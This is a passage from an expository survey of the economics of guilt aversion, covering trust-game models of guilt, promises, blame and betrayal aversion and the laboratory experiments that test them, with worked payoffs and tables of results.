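Guilt can support cooperation without guaranteeing it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of altruism, two cooperators get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If each player expects the other to cooperate, defecting earns 2 more but leaves the other 3 short of what they expected, so both cooperate when θ is above ⅔. If each expects the other to defect, defecting disappoints nobody, so mutual defection is an equilibrium at any θ. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that when everyone moves at once and nothing depends on chance, guilt never removes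 a pure equilibrium that selfish players would have.

Guilt aversion also differs from altruism. In another of their examples, Ann chooses between two actions that pay her the same. The safe one gives Bob $5. The risky one gives him $12 or nothing with equal probability, averaging $6. If Bob expects the risky action, it leaves him $3 short of his expected $6 on average, because half the time he gets nothing, while the safe one leaves him only $1 short. A guilt-averse Ann therefore chooses the safe action, although an altruist who cared about Bob's average payoff would choose the risky one.

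### What trust reveals

In the trust game that Battigalli uses in his lectures, Ann can stay out, which gives her and Bob $5 each, or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them $10 each, or grab $14 and leave her with nothing.

Sharing is worth 10 to Bob. Grabbing is worth 14, less θ times the payoff Ann expected, so he shares if θ times her expected payoff is greater than 4. If she trusted him thinking he would share with probability q, her expected payoff was 10q.

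Bob doesn't know q, but forward induction applies here as in the smaller trust game earlier. If Ann is rational and cares only about money, she gives up a certain $5 only if she expects at least $5 from trusting Bob. Grabbing would then leave her at least $5 below what she expected, so Bob shares if 5θ > 4, or θ > 4/5. If Ann knows that his θ is that high and that he reasons this way, she expects $10 and trusts him.

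In both games, θ must be above what Bob gains by grabbing divided by what Ann gave up to trust him, which is 4/5 in this game and 2/1 in the smaller one. If staying out paid Ann $8 instead of $5, a θ above ½ would be enough, because a bigger sacrifice shows that she expected more. Dufwenberg used this reasoning in a 2002 paper on marriage, in which one spouse invests in the other and risks being left.

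### Promises that make themselves true

Suppose Bob's θ is 0.6 and he thinks Ann gives a probability of 0.6 to his sharing, so that she expects $6. His guilt from grabbing would be 3.6, less than the extra $4 he would earn, so he grabs. If he first promises to share, and thinks this has made her 90% sure that he will, he believes she expects $9. His guilt from grabbing would then be 5.4, so he shares. Her belief in the promise gives him a reason to keep it. Gary Charness and Dufwenberg offered this explanation of why promises work in 2006.

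A promise can have this effect only if θ is between 0.4 and 0.8. With a lower θ, Bob would grab even if Ann were certain he would share. With a higher θ, being trusted is enough to make him share, while in between his choice depends on how confident she is. In this theory a promise works only by changing what Bob thinks Ann expects, so if he thinks she didn't believe it, he has no more reason to share than before, whereas someone who simply hated breaking his word would still keep it.

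Ann might also try to make Bob feel guilty by telling him she is counting on him. He has reason to doubt her, since she would gain by saying so whatever she expected. Trusting him is more convincing, because she would lose $5 if she was wrong about him.

Michael Bacharach, Gerardo Guerra and Daniel Zizzo used the term trust responsiveness for the tendency to fulfil trust because one believes one has been trusted. Possible causes include guilt and the wish to deserve someone's good opinion.

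### When nobody knows how guilty the other would feel

The argument for trust has so far required Ann to know Bob's θ, but Battigalli shows that she only needs to think it more likely than not that his θ is above 0.8. Trusting him then pays more than $5 on average. Her confidence can also lead Bob to share when his θ is lower. If she puts the probability at 70% and Bob knows this, he knows that she expects at least $7, so he shares if his θ is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

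Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni (2015), in *Incomplete Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game*, built this uncertainty into equilibrium models. One example uses the smaller game, where Bob can share $4 or take it. Bob's θ is either below 1, so that he always takes the money, or above 2, so that he shares with any rational Ann who trusts him. Ann trusts him if she thinks the high θ is more likely.

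Bob doesn't know how likely Ann thinks a high θ is. Suppose he starts out thinking her probability could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%, so his average estimate is 50%. If she trusts him, he can rule out everything below 50%, and his average estimate rises to 75%.

Attanasi and colleagues also analyse a model in which people can feel guilty in either role. Ann may then trust Bob partly because he is counting on it. They think this model suits experiments that draw both players from the same group, while a model in which only the trustee feels guilt may suit a firm and its worker. Under mild assumptions, their analysis implies that trustees who think more is expected of them will share more often.

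### Why guilt and reciprocity pull apart

A reciprocal Bob might share too, but he would respond to Ann's expectations in the opposite way. If Ann thinks he will share with probability q, she expects him to get 10q + 14(1 − q) = 14 − 4q dollars if she trusts him and $5 if she stays out. By the kindness formula of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, her kindness in trusting him is half the difference, or 4.5 − 2q. The more she expects him to share, the less kind her trust is, and the less reason he has to return the kindness by sharing.

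Sharing has a kindness of 5 and grabbing a kindness of −5. If Bob's sensitivity to reciprocity is r, he therefore shares if 10r(4.5 − 2q) is greater than 4. With guilt, he shares if 10θq is greater than 4. The table shows how much more utility Bob gets from sharing than from grabbing.

| Ann's probability that Bob will share | Guilt-averse Bob (θ = 0.6) | Reciprocal Bob (r = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
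| 0.5 | −1 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.25 |

An experimenter who could raise Bob's estimate of q without changing anything else could tell the two motives apart. If Bob has both motives, their effects may cancel out.

Reciprocity, unlike simple guilt, also depends on whether Ann chose to give Bob the money and on what she could have done instead. If a coin toss had put the money in his hands, a reciprocal Bob would feel he owed Ann nothing, but a guilt-averse Bob would still care about how much she had expected to get.

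### Blame and bad luck

With simple guilt, Bob minds letting Ann down even if she never finds out that he was responsible. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also modelled guilt from blame, in which he minds only what she thinks of him. His utility is then his payoff minus θ times how much she believes, at the end of the game, that he meant to let her down. Her belief depends on what she can observe.

They illustrate the difference with a theft. Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob independently decide whether to steal from her. A lone thief gets $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Cleo sees only whether her money is gone. Suppose everyone expects Ann and Bob to be honest, and both have a guilt sensitivity θ of 1.5. With simple guilt, Bob would gain $2 by stealing, but his guilt would be 1.5 × 2 = 3, so he doesn't steal, and neither does Ann.

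With guilt from blame, Cleo suspects both Ann and Bob, but she thinks only one of them stole, because two people deviating from honesty at once is far less likely than one. Her probabilities for the two add up to 1, so at least one of them would get no more than half the blame. With θ = 1.5, that person's guilt from stealing is at most 1.5 × 2 × ½ = 1.5, which is less than the $2 gain. Honesty can be an equilibrium only if θ is at least 2.

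Bad luck can hide a selfish choice in the same way. Charness and Dufwenberg used a trust game in which the trustee chooses whether to roll a die. If he rolls, he gets $10, and the trustor gets $12 with a probability of 5/6 and nothing otherwise. If he doesn't roll, he gets $14 and she gets nothing. She learns only her own payoff, so if she were certain that he would roll, she would attribute a payoff of nothing to bad luck. A trustee who cared only about blame would then feel no guilt about keeping the $14 and would not roll, so her certainty would be mistaken. With simple guilt, not rolling lowers her average payoff by $10 even if she blames bad luck, so he can be relied on to roll if his θ is high enough.

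### Pleasant surprises and unreasonable hopes

People who dislike giving others less than they expected may also enjoy giving them more. Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner developed a theory of surprising gifts in 2015 that includes both motives. We can add the second one to the trust game by supposing that Bob gains σ (sigma) for every dollar that Ann gets beyond what she expected. Sharing is now worth 10 + σ(10 − 10q), and he shares if

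10θq + 10σ(1 − q) > 4

Higher expectations make him more willing to share if θ is larger than σ, as before, and less willing if σ is larger. With θ = 0.3 and σ = 0.7, he shares if Ann's probability q is below 0.75 and grabs if it is above 0.75, because he gets little pleasure from giving her what she already expects. A group containing both kinds of people could show no relation between expectations and generosity on average, even though everyone in it cared about expectations.

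Expectations can also be too high to cause guilt. Battigalli suggests replacing E_j[π_j] in the formula with the smaller of what j expected and the most j could legitimately expect. This limit might be an equal share of the most the players could earn together. A taxi passenger with θ = 2 who thought $5 was the most a driver could reasonably expect would then tip $5 to a driver who expected $20, instead of emptying her wallet. This seems more realistic, but the theorist now has to specify what is legitimate, which probably depends on local custom. The limit also leaves out any resentment that would make the passenger want to punish the greedy driver by tipping nothing.

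### The fear of betrayal

So far, Ann has treated trusting Bob as equivalent to buying a lottery ticket with the same odds and prizes. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people see it that way. They suspected that being cheated hurts more than losing by chance, which economists call betrayal aversion.

In their experiment, a first mover could take $10 or risk getting either $15 or $8. There were three versions:

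- In the trust game, a second subject decided. He could reward trust, which gave both of them $15, or betray it, which gave him $22 and left the first mover with $8. If the first mover took the $10, he got $10 too.
- In the "risky dictator game", the payoffs to both people were the same as in the trust game, but a random draw decided between them.
- In the decision problem, a random draw decided, and there was no second person.

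Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first movers for the lowest probability of getting the $15 at which they would take the risk. If they had only asked whether first movers would take it, the answers would have mixed dislike of betrayal with how trustworthy they thought other people were. In the trust game, the true probability was the proportion of second movers in the session who had chosen to reward trust. If it was at least as high as a first mover's minimum, she took the risk, and otherwise she got $10. A first mover gains nothing by overstating her minimum. If she would accept 40% but asks for 50%, she misses a gamble she wants when the true figure is 45%.

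A person who cared only about her average earnings would ask for 2/7, or about 29%. The 85 first movers asked for more:

| | Average minimum | Median minimum | First movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 54% | 50% | 31 |
| Risky dictator game | 32% | 29% | 29 |
| Decision problem | 37% | 30% | 25 |

The difference between the trust game and the risky dictator game is statistically significant, but the difference between the other two is not. Disappointment can't account for the result, because losing a lottery leaves a person just as far below her expectations. Inequity aversion can't account for it either, because each person's payoffs were the same in the first two versions.

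Of the 31 second movers, 9 rewarded trust, so the first movers could not have had anything close to 54%. Guilt gives second movers only a weak incentive here, because betrayal earns them $7, while a first mover who gave up $10 and gets $8 may be only $2 short of what she expected. By the forward-induction argument, trust is certain to be rewarded only if θ is above 3.5.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, provide a formula for the size of the cost. Let s be the minimum probability a person asks for in the risky dictator game, and let b be the cost of betrayal as a fraction of the difference in utility between the good and bad outcomes. Her minimum in the trust game is then

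(s + b) / (1 + b)

The averages of 32% and 54% imply that b is about 0.48. If utility is proportional to money, being betrayed is as bad as losing $3.35 on top of the $2 that the first mover has already lost.

Bohnet and colleagues repeated the experiment in five more countries, with 688 new subjects. Across all six countries, including the United States, the lowest chance of a good outcome that people would accept was 15 percentage points higher in the trust game than in the risky dictator game. The gap was 25 points in Oman, 22 in the United States, 16 in Turkey, 11 in Switzerland, 9 in China and 8 in Brazil. It was not statistically significant in China or Brazil, and only marginally so in Switzerland.

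### Is it really betrayal?

Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledged that people might ask for better odds when a person decides the outcome for other reasons, such as wanting to stay in control or to avoid depending on someone's kindness. Later critics have focused on how the experimenters measured the odds.

If a person maximises expected utility, her minimum shouldn't depend on what she thinks the true probability is. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, objected that most people don't maximise expected utility. Subjects chose their minimum before learning the true probability, and people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, so subjects' guesses about the true probability could affect their answers.

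Polipciuc and Strobel (2021), in *Testing the elicitation procedure of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, registered an experiment to check this. In the resulting paper, *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, the same people stated lower minimums when their prospects were worse. This matters because, as Bohnet and colleagues noted, subjects might expect worse odds from an experimenter's lottery than from their fellow students. If so, they would state a lower minimum for the lottery even without fear of betrayal.

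Li and colleagues measured attitudes to uncertainty among 248 students in Rotterdam. Some bet on a card with an unknown marking, some on which of three snacks another student would choose, and some on what another student would do as trustee. For each bet, the experimenters found what known probability of winning €15 the student considered equally good. They found an aversion to uncertainty about the card but none about the snack or the trustee. However, students could win by betting that the trustee would be selfish, and a student who won that bet was not betrayed. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people dislike uncertainty about a trustee than of whether being cheated hurts.

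Experiments that compare trusting a person with playing a lottery at the same odds cast more serious doubt on betrayal aversion. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2012) told participants that their chance of meeting a trustworthy person was either 46% or 80%, and also offered them a lottery. They found no betrayal aversion. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two further studies with 841 participants, who were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery. It considers "principled trustfulness" as an explanation, meaning that people trust others despite their doubts because showing distrust makes them uncomfortable.

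Other experiments do find betrayal aversion. The review *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a brain-imaging study in which Jason Aimone and colleagues had people play 41 rounds where a human had made the trustee's decision and 41 where a computer made it at random. A real person received the trustee's payoff in both. People trusted 63% of the time when the computer decided and 49% when a human had, though men accounted for the difference.

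In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, Aimone and Daniel Houser kept the probability of betrayal the same and varied whether investors could find out that their own partner had betrayed them. Investors who could find out invested about a third less. This is the most informative result for a theory of belief-dependent motives, because neither the money nor the odds changed. It also suggests why the evidence conflicts. People may dislike knowing that a particular person cheated them more than they dislike relying on people in general, and they may also dislike insulting a stranger by refusing to trust him. Which feeling is stronger could depend on details such as whether an experiment asks people to state a minimum probability or simply to choose.

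Betrayal aversion can help the people who have it. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* reports that betrayal aversion made investors less willing to trust at any given rate of return, but that trustees returned more when investors were betrayal-averse. The higher returns offset investors' reluctance to trust. Simple guilt doesn't fully explain the trustees' response, because it counts only how much less money an investor receives than expected. A trustee who also cared about the extra pain of betrayal would have another reason to share.

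## Experiments on guilt, promises and expectations

Unlike altruism, inequity aversion and reciprocity, guilt aversion predicts that a trustee shares more readily the more he thinks the trustor expects of him. To test for this, experimenters need to know what the trustee thinks the trustor expects, and the simplest way to learn this is to ask him.

### Guessing other people's guesses

Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy published an experiment in 2000 using a "lost wallet" game. The first player could take a sum of money, always less than 20 Dutch guilders, or leave it. If she left it, the second player divided 20 guilders between them. Second players were also asked to guess how much first players expected to get, and those who guessed higher gave more.

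The same experiment cast doubt on one step in the theory. By forward induction, a trustor who gives up more must expect more back, so a guilt-averse trustee should return more to her. Dufwenberg and Gneezy varied the sum that trustors could take, but trustees didn't return more when it was larger. Many trustors who left the money expected to get back less than they had given up, whereas a rational person who cared only about money would have taken it.

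Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used the trust game with a die, in which rolling costs the trustee $4 and earns the trustor $10 on average. If the trustor stays out, each player gets $5, or $7 in some sessions. They ran the game with 230 pairs at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and in some sessions let one player write to the other before they played. Each trustee chose without knowing whether the trustor had trusted him, a procedure called the strategy method. Trustors then guessed what percentage of trustees would roll, and trustees guessed the average guess of the trustors who had trusted.

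| Payoff from staying out, and who could write | Pairs | Trustees who rolled | Average guess of those who rolled | Average guess of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, nobody | 45 | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| $5, trustee | 42 | 67% | 73% | 45% |
| $5, trustor | 46 | 39% | 70% | 50% |
| $7, nobody | 48 | 25% | 69% | 42% |
| $7, trustee | 49 | 49% | 67% | 37% |

In all five versions, trustees who rolled gave higher estimates of trustors' expectations than trustees who did not, by 15 to 30 percentage points, as guilt aversion predicts. But raising the payoff for staying out from $5 to $7 made trustees less willing to roll, although a trustor who gives up more should expect more. Reciprocity can explain the drop, because the trustee would also have got $7 if the trustor had stayed out, so trusting him did him less of a favour.

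### What a paid guess measures

The guilt formula uses the average of the trustee's beliefs about how much the trustor expects. Experimenters pay subjects for accurate guesses so that they answer seriously, but the payment affects what they report.

Charness and Dufwenberg paid trustees $5 for a guess within five points of the trustors' actual average guess. A trustee therefore does best to give the answer most likely to be nearly right, which need not be his average belief. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that trustors' guesses average about 90% and a 40% chance that they average about 20%. His average belief is 62%, but his best answer is 90%. The question also covered all the trustors who had trusted, whereas a guilt-averse trustee should care about what his own partner expects, and that partner may have read a persuasive letter from him. Charness and Dufwenberg accepted these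 defects because the method was easy to explain and they only needed a rough estimate.

Scoring rules such as the one in the flowers example avoid the first problem, but they give subjects little reason to think hard. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, Vanberg (2008) asked recipients whether the other player would roll and gave them five possible answers. "Certainly" paid 65 cents if the other player rolled and 15 if not, "probably" paid 60 or 35, and "unsure" paid 50 either way. A recipient who put the chance at 70% would earn 52.5 cents on average by answering "probably" and 50 cents by answering "certainly" or "unsure", so choosing either of those instead would cost her only 2.5 cents on average.

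A paid guess can also work as insurance. A trustor who has trusted loses money if trustees turn out to be selfish. If she dislikes risk, she may guess a low percentage to win something in that event. Vanberg prevented this by never paying for a guess and a decision from the same round.

The timing of the belief question also matters. Asking it before the choice draws subjects' attention to expectations they might otherwise have ignored, while asking it afterwards, as Charness and Dufwenberg did, lets them choose an answer that justifies what they have just done.

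### The false-consensus objection

Even a perfect measure of trustees' beliefs would not show that those beliefs cause their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House described the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people think and act as we do. A trustee who wants to roll for some other reason, such as altruism, may assume that most trustees will roll and that trustors know it. He will then report that trustors expect a lot, even if he doesn't care what they expect.

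Trustees who use their own inclination to predict what others will do need not be making a mistake, as Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989. Suppose a trustee thinks the proportion of trustees who will roll is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. His own inclination is a sample of one, so he should raise his estimate from 50% to 67% if he wants to roll and lower it to 33% if he doesn't. If trustees also think that trustors have a fair idea of what trustees do, the two kinds of trustee will differ by about 33 points in their guesses about what trustors expect. This is slightly more than the gaps Charness and Dufwenberg found, and it requires no guilt. They acknowledged that their design could not rule out this explanation.

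One response is to correct for the consensus effect statistically. Charles Bellemare, Alexander Sebald and Martin Strobel did so in 2011 in an experiment with a large, representative sample of the Dutch population. They estimated that people would pay between 40 and 80 cents to avoid letting another person down by one euro, and that ignoring the consensus effect would roughly double the estimate. This puts θ in the guilt formula between 0.4 and 0.8. In the game with the die, a trustee with θ = 0.8 rolls if he thinks the trustor gave rolling a probability above one half. A trustee with θ = 0.4 is at most indifferent, even if he thinks the trustor was certain he would roll.

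### Disclosing what people expect

Another response is to tell the decision-maker what the other person expects, so that his own inclinations can't influence his belief. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues did this in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2007; journal version 2010), which reports three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. They asked recipients or trustors what they thought others would do, and showed each answer to the person's partner before the partner decided.

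In the dictator game, one person divides money and the other has no move. Recipients guessed, on average, that they would get 32% of the money, and the dictators gave 24%. The table shows the correlation between what the decision-maker read and what he did.

| Game | Decisions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, Stockholm | 84 | −0.08 |
| Trust game, Bergen | 88 | 0.09 |
| Trust game with the die, Bergen | 44 | −0.07 |

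None of these is significantly different from zero. In the game with the die, trustees who rolled had read an average guess of 42%, and those who didn't had read 46%. With the same payoffs and no messages, Charness and Dufwenberg had trustees make the guesses themselves and found averages of 54% for those who rolled and 40% for those who didn't. This difference suggests that false consensus produced much of the original correlation.

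Some people may still feel guilty. By our calculation, the usual margin of error allows a true correlation of up to about 0.14 in the dictator game, 0.29 in the first trust game and 0.23 in the game with the die.

Disclosure also gives recipients a reason to exaggerate their guesses if they know their partners will read them. Ellingsen and colleagues therefore didn't tell recipients that anyone would see their guesses, and told the dictators that the recipients hadn't known. Critics worry that recipients may still suspect how their guesses will be used and inflate them, and that dictators may discount the guesses or wonder what the experimenter is hiding from them. According to Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, Ellingsen and colleagues replied that they had told nobody anything false, and none of their subjects complained of being misled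 when they learned how the experimenters had used their guesses.

### Opposite reactions that cancel out

Giving and expectations could also be uncorrelated across a group because people react in opposite ways, some to avoid disappointing others and some to surprise them. In 2015, Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner tested their theory of surprising gifts with a dictator game in which each dictator said how much he would give at several levels of recipient expectation. The group as a whole showed no significant correlation, as in the earlier experiments. Among the dictators who responded clearly to expectations, about 70% gave more when the recipient expected more and about 30% gave less.

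The surprise-seekers would have to react more than twice as strongly as the guilt-averse for a 70–30 split to cancel exactly. More likely, the two groups' responses partly cancelled, and dictators who did not respond to expectations diluted the remaining effect. Asking each subject to choose for every level of expectation also makes the experimenter's interest in expectations obvious, and some subjects may respond for that reason.

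Dhami and colleagues had two players each decide how much to contribute to a common fund after receiving a signal of what the other expected them to contribute. In one version of the experiment, each subject answered for several levels of expectation, and in the other for only one. In both versions, people contributed more when their partner expected more. Among those who responded clearly in the version with several levels, 95% were mainly guilt-averse and 5% mainly surprise-seeking.

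These results support guilt more strongly than those of any other disclosure study here, but another motive could produce them. If people in this game assume that others are like them, a partner who expects a large contribution probably plans to make one. A person who likes to match what others contribute would then give more to a partner who expects more, without feeling guilt. The dictator game doesn't have this problem because the recipient doesn't contribute.

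The relation between recipients' expectations and dictators' giving may also not be a straight line. Khalmetski in 2016, Loukas Balafoutas and Helena Fornwagner in 2017, and Anastasia Danilov and colleagues in 2021 found an inverse U, in which dictators gave less to people who expected very little or very much than to people in between. This fits the idea that only reasonable expectations cause guilt, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg's suspicion that a taxi passenger might enjoy disappointing a greedy driver. Because of this shape, a simple correlation can miss guilt. When Ellingsen and colleagues left out the recipients who hoped for more than half the money and the four dictators who gave everything away, the correlation rose from −0.08 to 0.10 but still wasn't significant.

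### Why people keep promises

In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, 48 of the 91 trustees who could send a message promised to roll or said that they would. Of these, 79% chose to roll, compared with 33% of the others. Trustors trusted 79% of those who promised and 37% of those who didn't. Neither other messages from trustees nor messages from trustors increased cooperation.

If promises work through expectations, as Charness and Dufwenberg argued, a promise should change behaviour only as much as it changes what the trustee thinks the trustor expects. Trustees who had promised guessed that trustors put the chance of rolling at 63%, compared with 55% for trustees who had not promised. In Charness and Dufwenberg's regression on some of their data, a difference of this size goes with about 8 more trustees in 100 rolling, but trustees who had promised actually rolled more often by 46 in 100.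 Part of the gap may come from a flaw in the question, which was about trustors in general, and part from people who planned to roll probably being more willing to promise it.

The rival explanation, which Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson modeled in 2004, is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Charness and Dufwenberg argued against it with the same regression, in which trustees who could write to the trustor were no more likely to roll than trustees with the same guess who could only receive a letter. But if a trustee's guess partly reflects what he has already decided to do, comparing trustees with the same guess hides some of the effect of the promise.

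### Switching partners

Vanberg designed an experiment to separate a promise from the expectation it creates. He had 192 students in Jena, 32 at a time, play eight rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, two players exchanged messages before a random draw made one of them the dictator. The dictator then chose between the same payoffs as the trustee in the game with the die. Neither player knew during the exchange who would be the dictator, so most promised to roll if chosen.

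After players exchanged messages, half the dictators got a new recipient. Dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, but recipients didn't know whether they had a new partner. The switch therefore couldn't affect the expectations of recipients who had received a promise. If dictators care only about recipients' expectations, they should keep promises made by someone else as often as their own.

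The table covers dictators who had promised to roll. A guess of 100% would mean that the dictator thought the recipient had answered "certainly".

| | Same recipient | New recipient, who had received someone else's promise | New recipient, who had received no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's average guess at what the recipient expects | 80% | 76% | 62% |
| Dictators who rolled | 73% | 54% | 52% |
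| Decisions | 309 | 238 | 56 |

When someone else had made a promise to a stranger, dictators believed that she expected almost as much as their own partner would have, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to roll for her than for their own partner. They rolled almost as often for strangers who had received no promise, although they thought those strangers expected much less. Simple guilt can't explain either result. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping their own promises in itself.

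The experiment does not rule out a narrower kind of guilt, in which a dictator feels responsible only for expectations that he has raised himself. He would then feel no guilt about knowingly disappointing a stranger who had relied on someone else's promise.

Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in 2017 by changing expectations while leaving the promise in place. After the messages, a chance device decided whether the person who had promised could keep his word, and the experimenters varied how reliable the device was. Recipients expected less from the same promise when they learned that the device was unreliable. People who were able to keep their promise were more likely to do so when the other person's expectations were higher. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed that guilt about disappointing someone's expectations depends on having made her a promise. This fits both their results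 and Vanberg's.

It is still unclear whether people keep promises because they care about keeping their word or because they care about others' expectations, partly because the same researchers have found evidence for both. Stringhi (2024) summarises the exchange in *Guilt and Fairness*. In 2019, Giovanni Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg, Stefano Papa and Francesco Passarelli varied promises and expectations independently, and their results favoured a preference for keeping one's word. In 2023, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa returned to partner-switching, and their results favoured expectations. They argued that Vanberg had studied informal agreements, since both players could promise before they knew their roles, whereas an ordinary promise goes one way. If they are right, a broken agreement and a broken promise may trouble people for different reasons.

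### Who is prone to guilt

Another approach is to measure how prone people are to guilt and see whether this predicts what they do. In *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, Bracht and Regner (2013) used psychologists' questionnaires about guilt and shame, and found that a person's disposition to guilt was linked to behaviour in a partnership game, in addition to promises and beliefs about the partner's expectations. This evidence is useful because the questionnaires don't mention the game, so subjects' plans for the game are unlikely to affect their answers.

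In 2011, Luke Chang, Alec Smith, Dufwenberg and Alan Sanfey looked for signs of guilt by scanning the brains of trustees as they decided how much to return. When trustees returned what they thought the trustor expected, activity was higher in areas including the insula, which earlier studies had linked to expectations that turn out wrong. When they kept more money, activity was higher in areas including the nucleus accumbens, which responds to rewards. The results suggest that the two kinds of decision involve different processes. They don't establish whether expectations cause generosity, because the insula is active in many other situations and the trustees themselves reported what they thought trustors expected.

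Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, measured both guilt and reciprocity in 320 subjects. A trustor and a trustee have €1 each. If the trustor continues, the trustee can split €4 equally or take it all. Each trustee imagined that he had taken the €4 and could pay some of it back. He wrote down how much he would return if the trustor had expected him to share with a probability of 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%.

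The two motives predict opposite answers. The table gives the amounts the paper's formulas imply for a trustee with only one of these motives, at sensitivities chosen for illustration.

| Trustor's probability of sharing | Amount a guilt-averse trustee pays back | Amount a reciprocal trustee pays back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €2.33 |
| 50% | €0.55 | €1.00 |
| 100% | €1.44 | €0 |

Of the 160 trustees, 55% gave answers that fitted a model in which guilt was the main motive. Reciprocity was the main motive for 16%, 15% were selfish, and 9% returned a fixed amount whatever the trustor had expected. For the remaining 5%, reciprocity was the stronger motive when the trustor expected little, and guilt was stronger when the trustor expected a lot.

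Attanasi and colleagues then had half the pairs play the game after the trustor had seen her partner's answers. Theory predicts that she will trust a partner who is prone to guilt, and that he will share because he knows she now expects it. Trustors continued 50 percentage points more often with partners whose answers implied strong guilt than with the others, and those partners shared 46 percentage points more often. Without disclosure, trustors could not tell the two groups apart and treated them alike.

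Disclosing trustees' questionnaire answers clearly changed what trustors did. The effect on guilt-prone trustees, which is the more important test of the theory, was weaker. They shared 23 percentage points more often than similar trustees whose answers stayed private, a difference that is only marginally significant. Trustees were not paid for the questionnaire, so generous answers cost them nothing, and a trustee whose partner had read his answers might have shared to look consistent. When participants stated their beliefs, a correct guess earned €5, more than anyone could win in the game itself. Only exact guesses were paid, which again rewards giving the most likely answer rather than the average one.

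### Guilt towards someone with nothing to lose

In the original formula, a person feels guilty only about someone whose payoff falls short of what she expected. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023), in *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, tested this with a third player. Player A has €17, player B has €10 and player C has €3. A can send B €2.50. B then either keeps €2 and passes the rest to C, or passes on everything. The experimenters double whatever B passes on.

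Across four versions, the €2.50 came from either A or C, and the doubled money went to either A or C. B could make his choice depend on what one of the others thought he would do. In one version, the money came from A and went back to A, while C kept her €3 whatever happened. According to the formula, C's expectations shouldn't matter to B in this version, because he can't reduce her payoff.

About 26% of B players behaved as if they were guilt-averse, twice as many as showed any other pattern of responding to beliefs. The proportion was about the same whether the person whose expectations they read stood to gain from B's choice, had supplied the money, or had no stake, and whether or not that person had made a decision in the game.

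This conflicts with the formula but not with ordinary ideas of guilt. People can feel guilty about ignoring a dead relative's wishes, although the relative loses nothing. The researchers suggest that guilt depends on what other people expect someone to do, even if it affects only a third person's money. B might instead have been following a norm, treating an onlooker's opinion as a hint about what most people consider right. An extra treatment, in which B also knew the other player's true belief, showed that he wasn't using one player's expectations to guess the other's, but it didn't test whether he was looking for guidance on how to behave.

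### Raising the trustor's stakes

Most of these studies changed or disclosed beliefs. Stringhi instead changed the trustor's money, so that guilt and inequity aversion would pull in opposite directions. In his experiment, 128 students at Bocconi University in Milan, half of them trustees, played eight rounds with a different partner each time. In one condition, he doubled everything the trustor could earn and left the trustee's payoffs unchanged. The payoffs below list the trustor's first, and q is the trustee's estimate of how likely the trustor thinks he is to share.

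| | Normal stakes | Trustor's stakes doubled |
|---|---|---|
| She stays out | €4, €4 | €8, €4 |
| She trusts and he shares | €8, €8 | €16, €8 |
| She trusts and he takes | €0, €11 | €0, €11 |
| A guilt-averse trustee shares if | θq > 0.375 | θq > 0.188 |
| An inequity-averse trustee shares if | β > 0.27 | β > 0.27 + 0.73α |
| How often trustees shared | 44.1% | 20.3% |

Doubling the stakes gives the trustor more to lose, so a guilt-averse trustee should share more often. An inequity-averse trustee should share less often, because sharing now leaves him with €8 less than the trustor, and α measures how much he dislikes having less. The rate of sharing fell by more than half. Trustors apparently expected this, since the proportion who trusted fell from 34.4% to 14.1%.

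When the stakes were doubled, trustees' average guess at the probability that trustors gave to sharing also fell, from 35% to 20%. Guilt still doesn't explain the drop in sharing, because at those averages a trustor expected €2.80 from trusting at normal stakes and €3.20 at doubled stakes, so a trustee who took all the money would have disappointed her slightly more. The journal version, Stringhi (2026), also gives the figures for each round. In the first round, before anybody had learned from experience, 44% of trustees shared at normal stakes and 16% at doubled stakes, although their guesses in the two conditions did not differ significantly.

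This is strong evidence that trustees' dislike of falling behind outweighed any guilt about a trustor who was already better off, but not that they felt no guilt. Stringhi found a correlation of 0.45 between trustees' guesses and their sharing, which guilt predicts and inequity aversion doesn't. But the trustees made these guesses themselves, so the correlation is open to the false-consensus objection.

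Inequity aversion cannot explain everyone's behaviour either. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions that β is less than 1 and no larger than α, no trustee should have shared at doubled stakes, yet trustees chose to share in 52 of 256 decisions. They could have done so out of altruism, since sharing now gave the trustor €16 and cost the trustee €3, or out of guilt.

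## Frustration and anger

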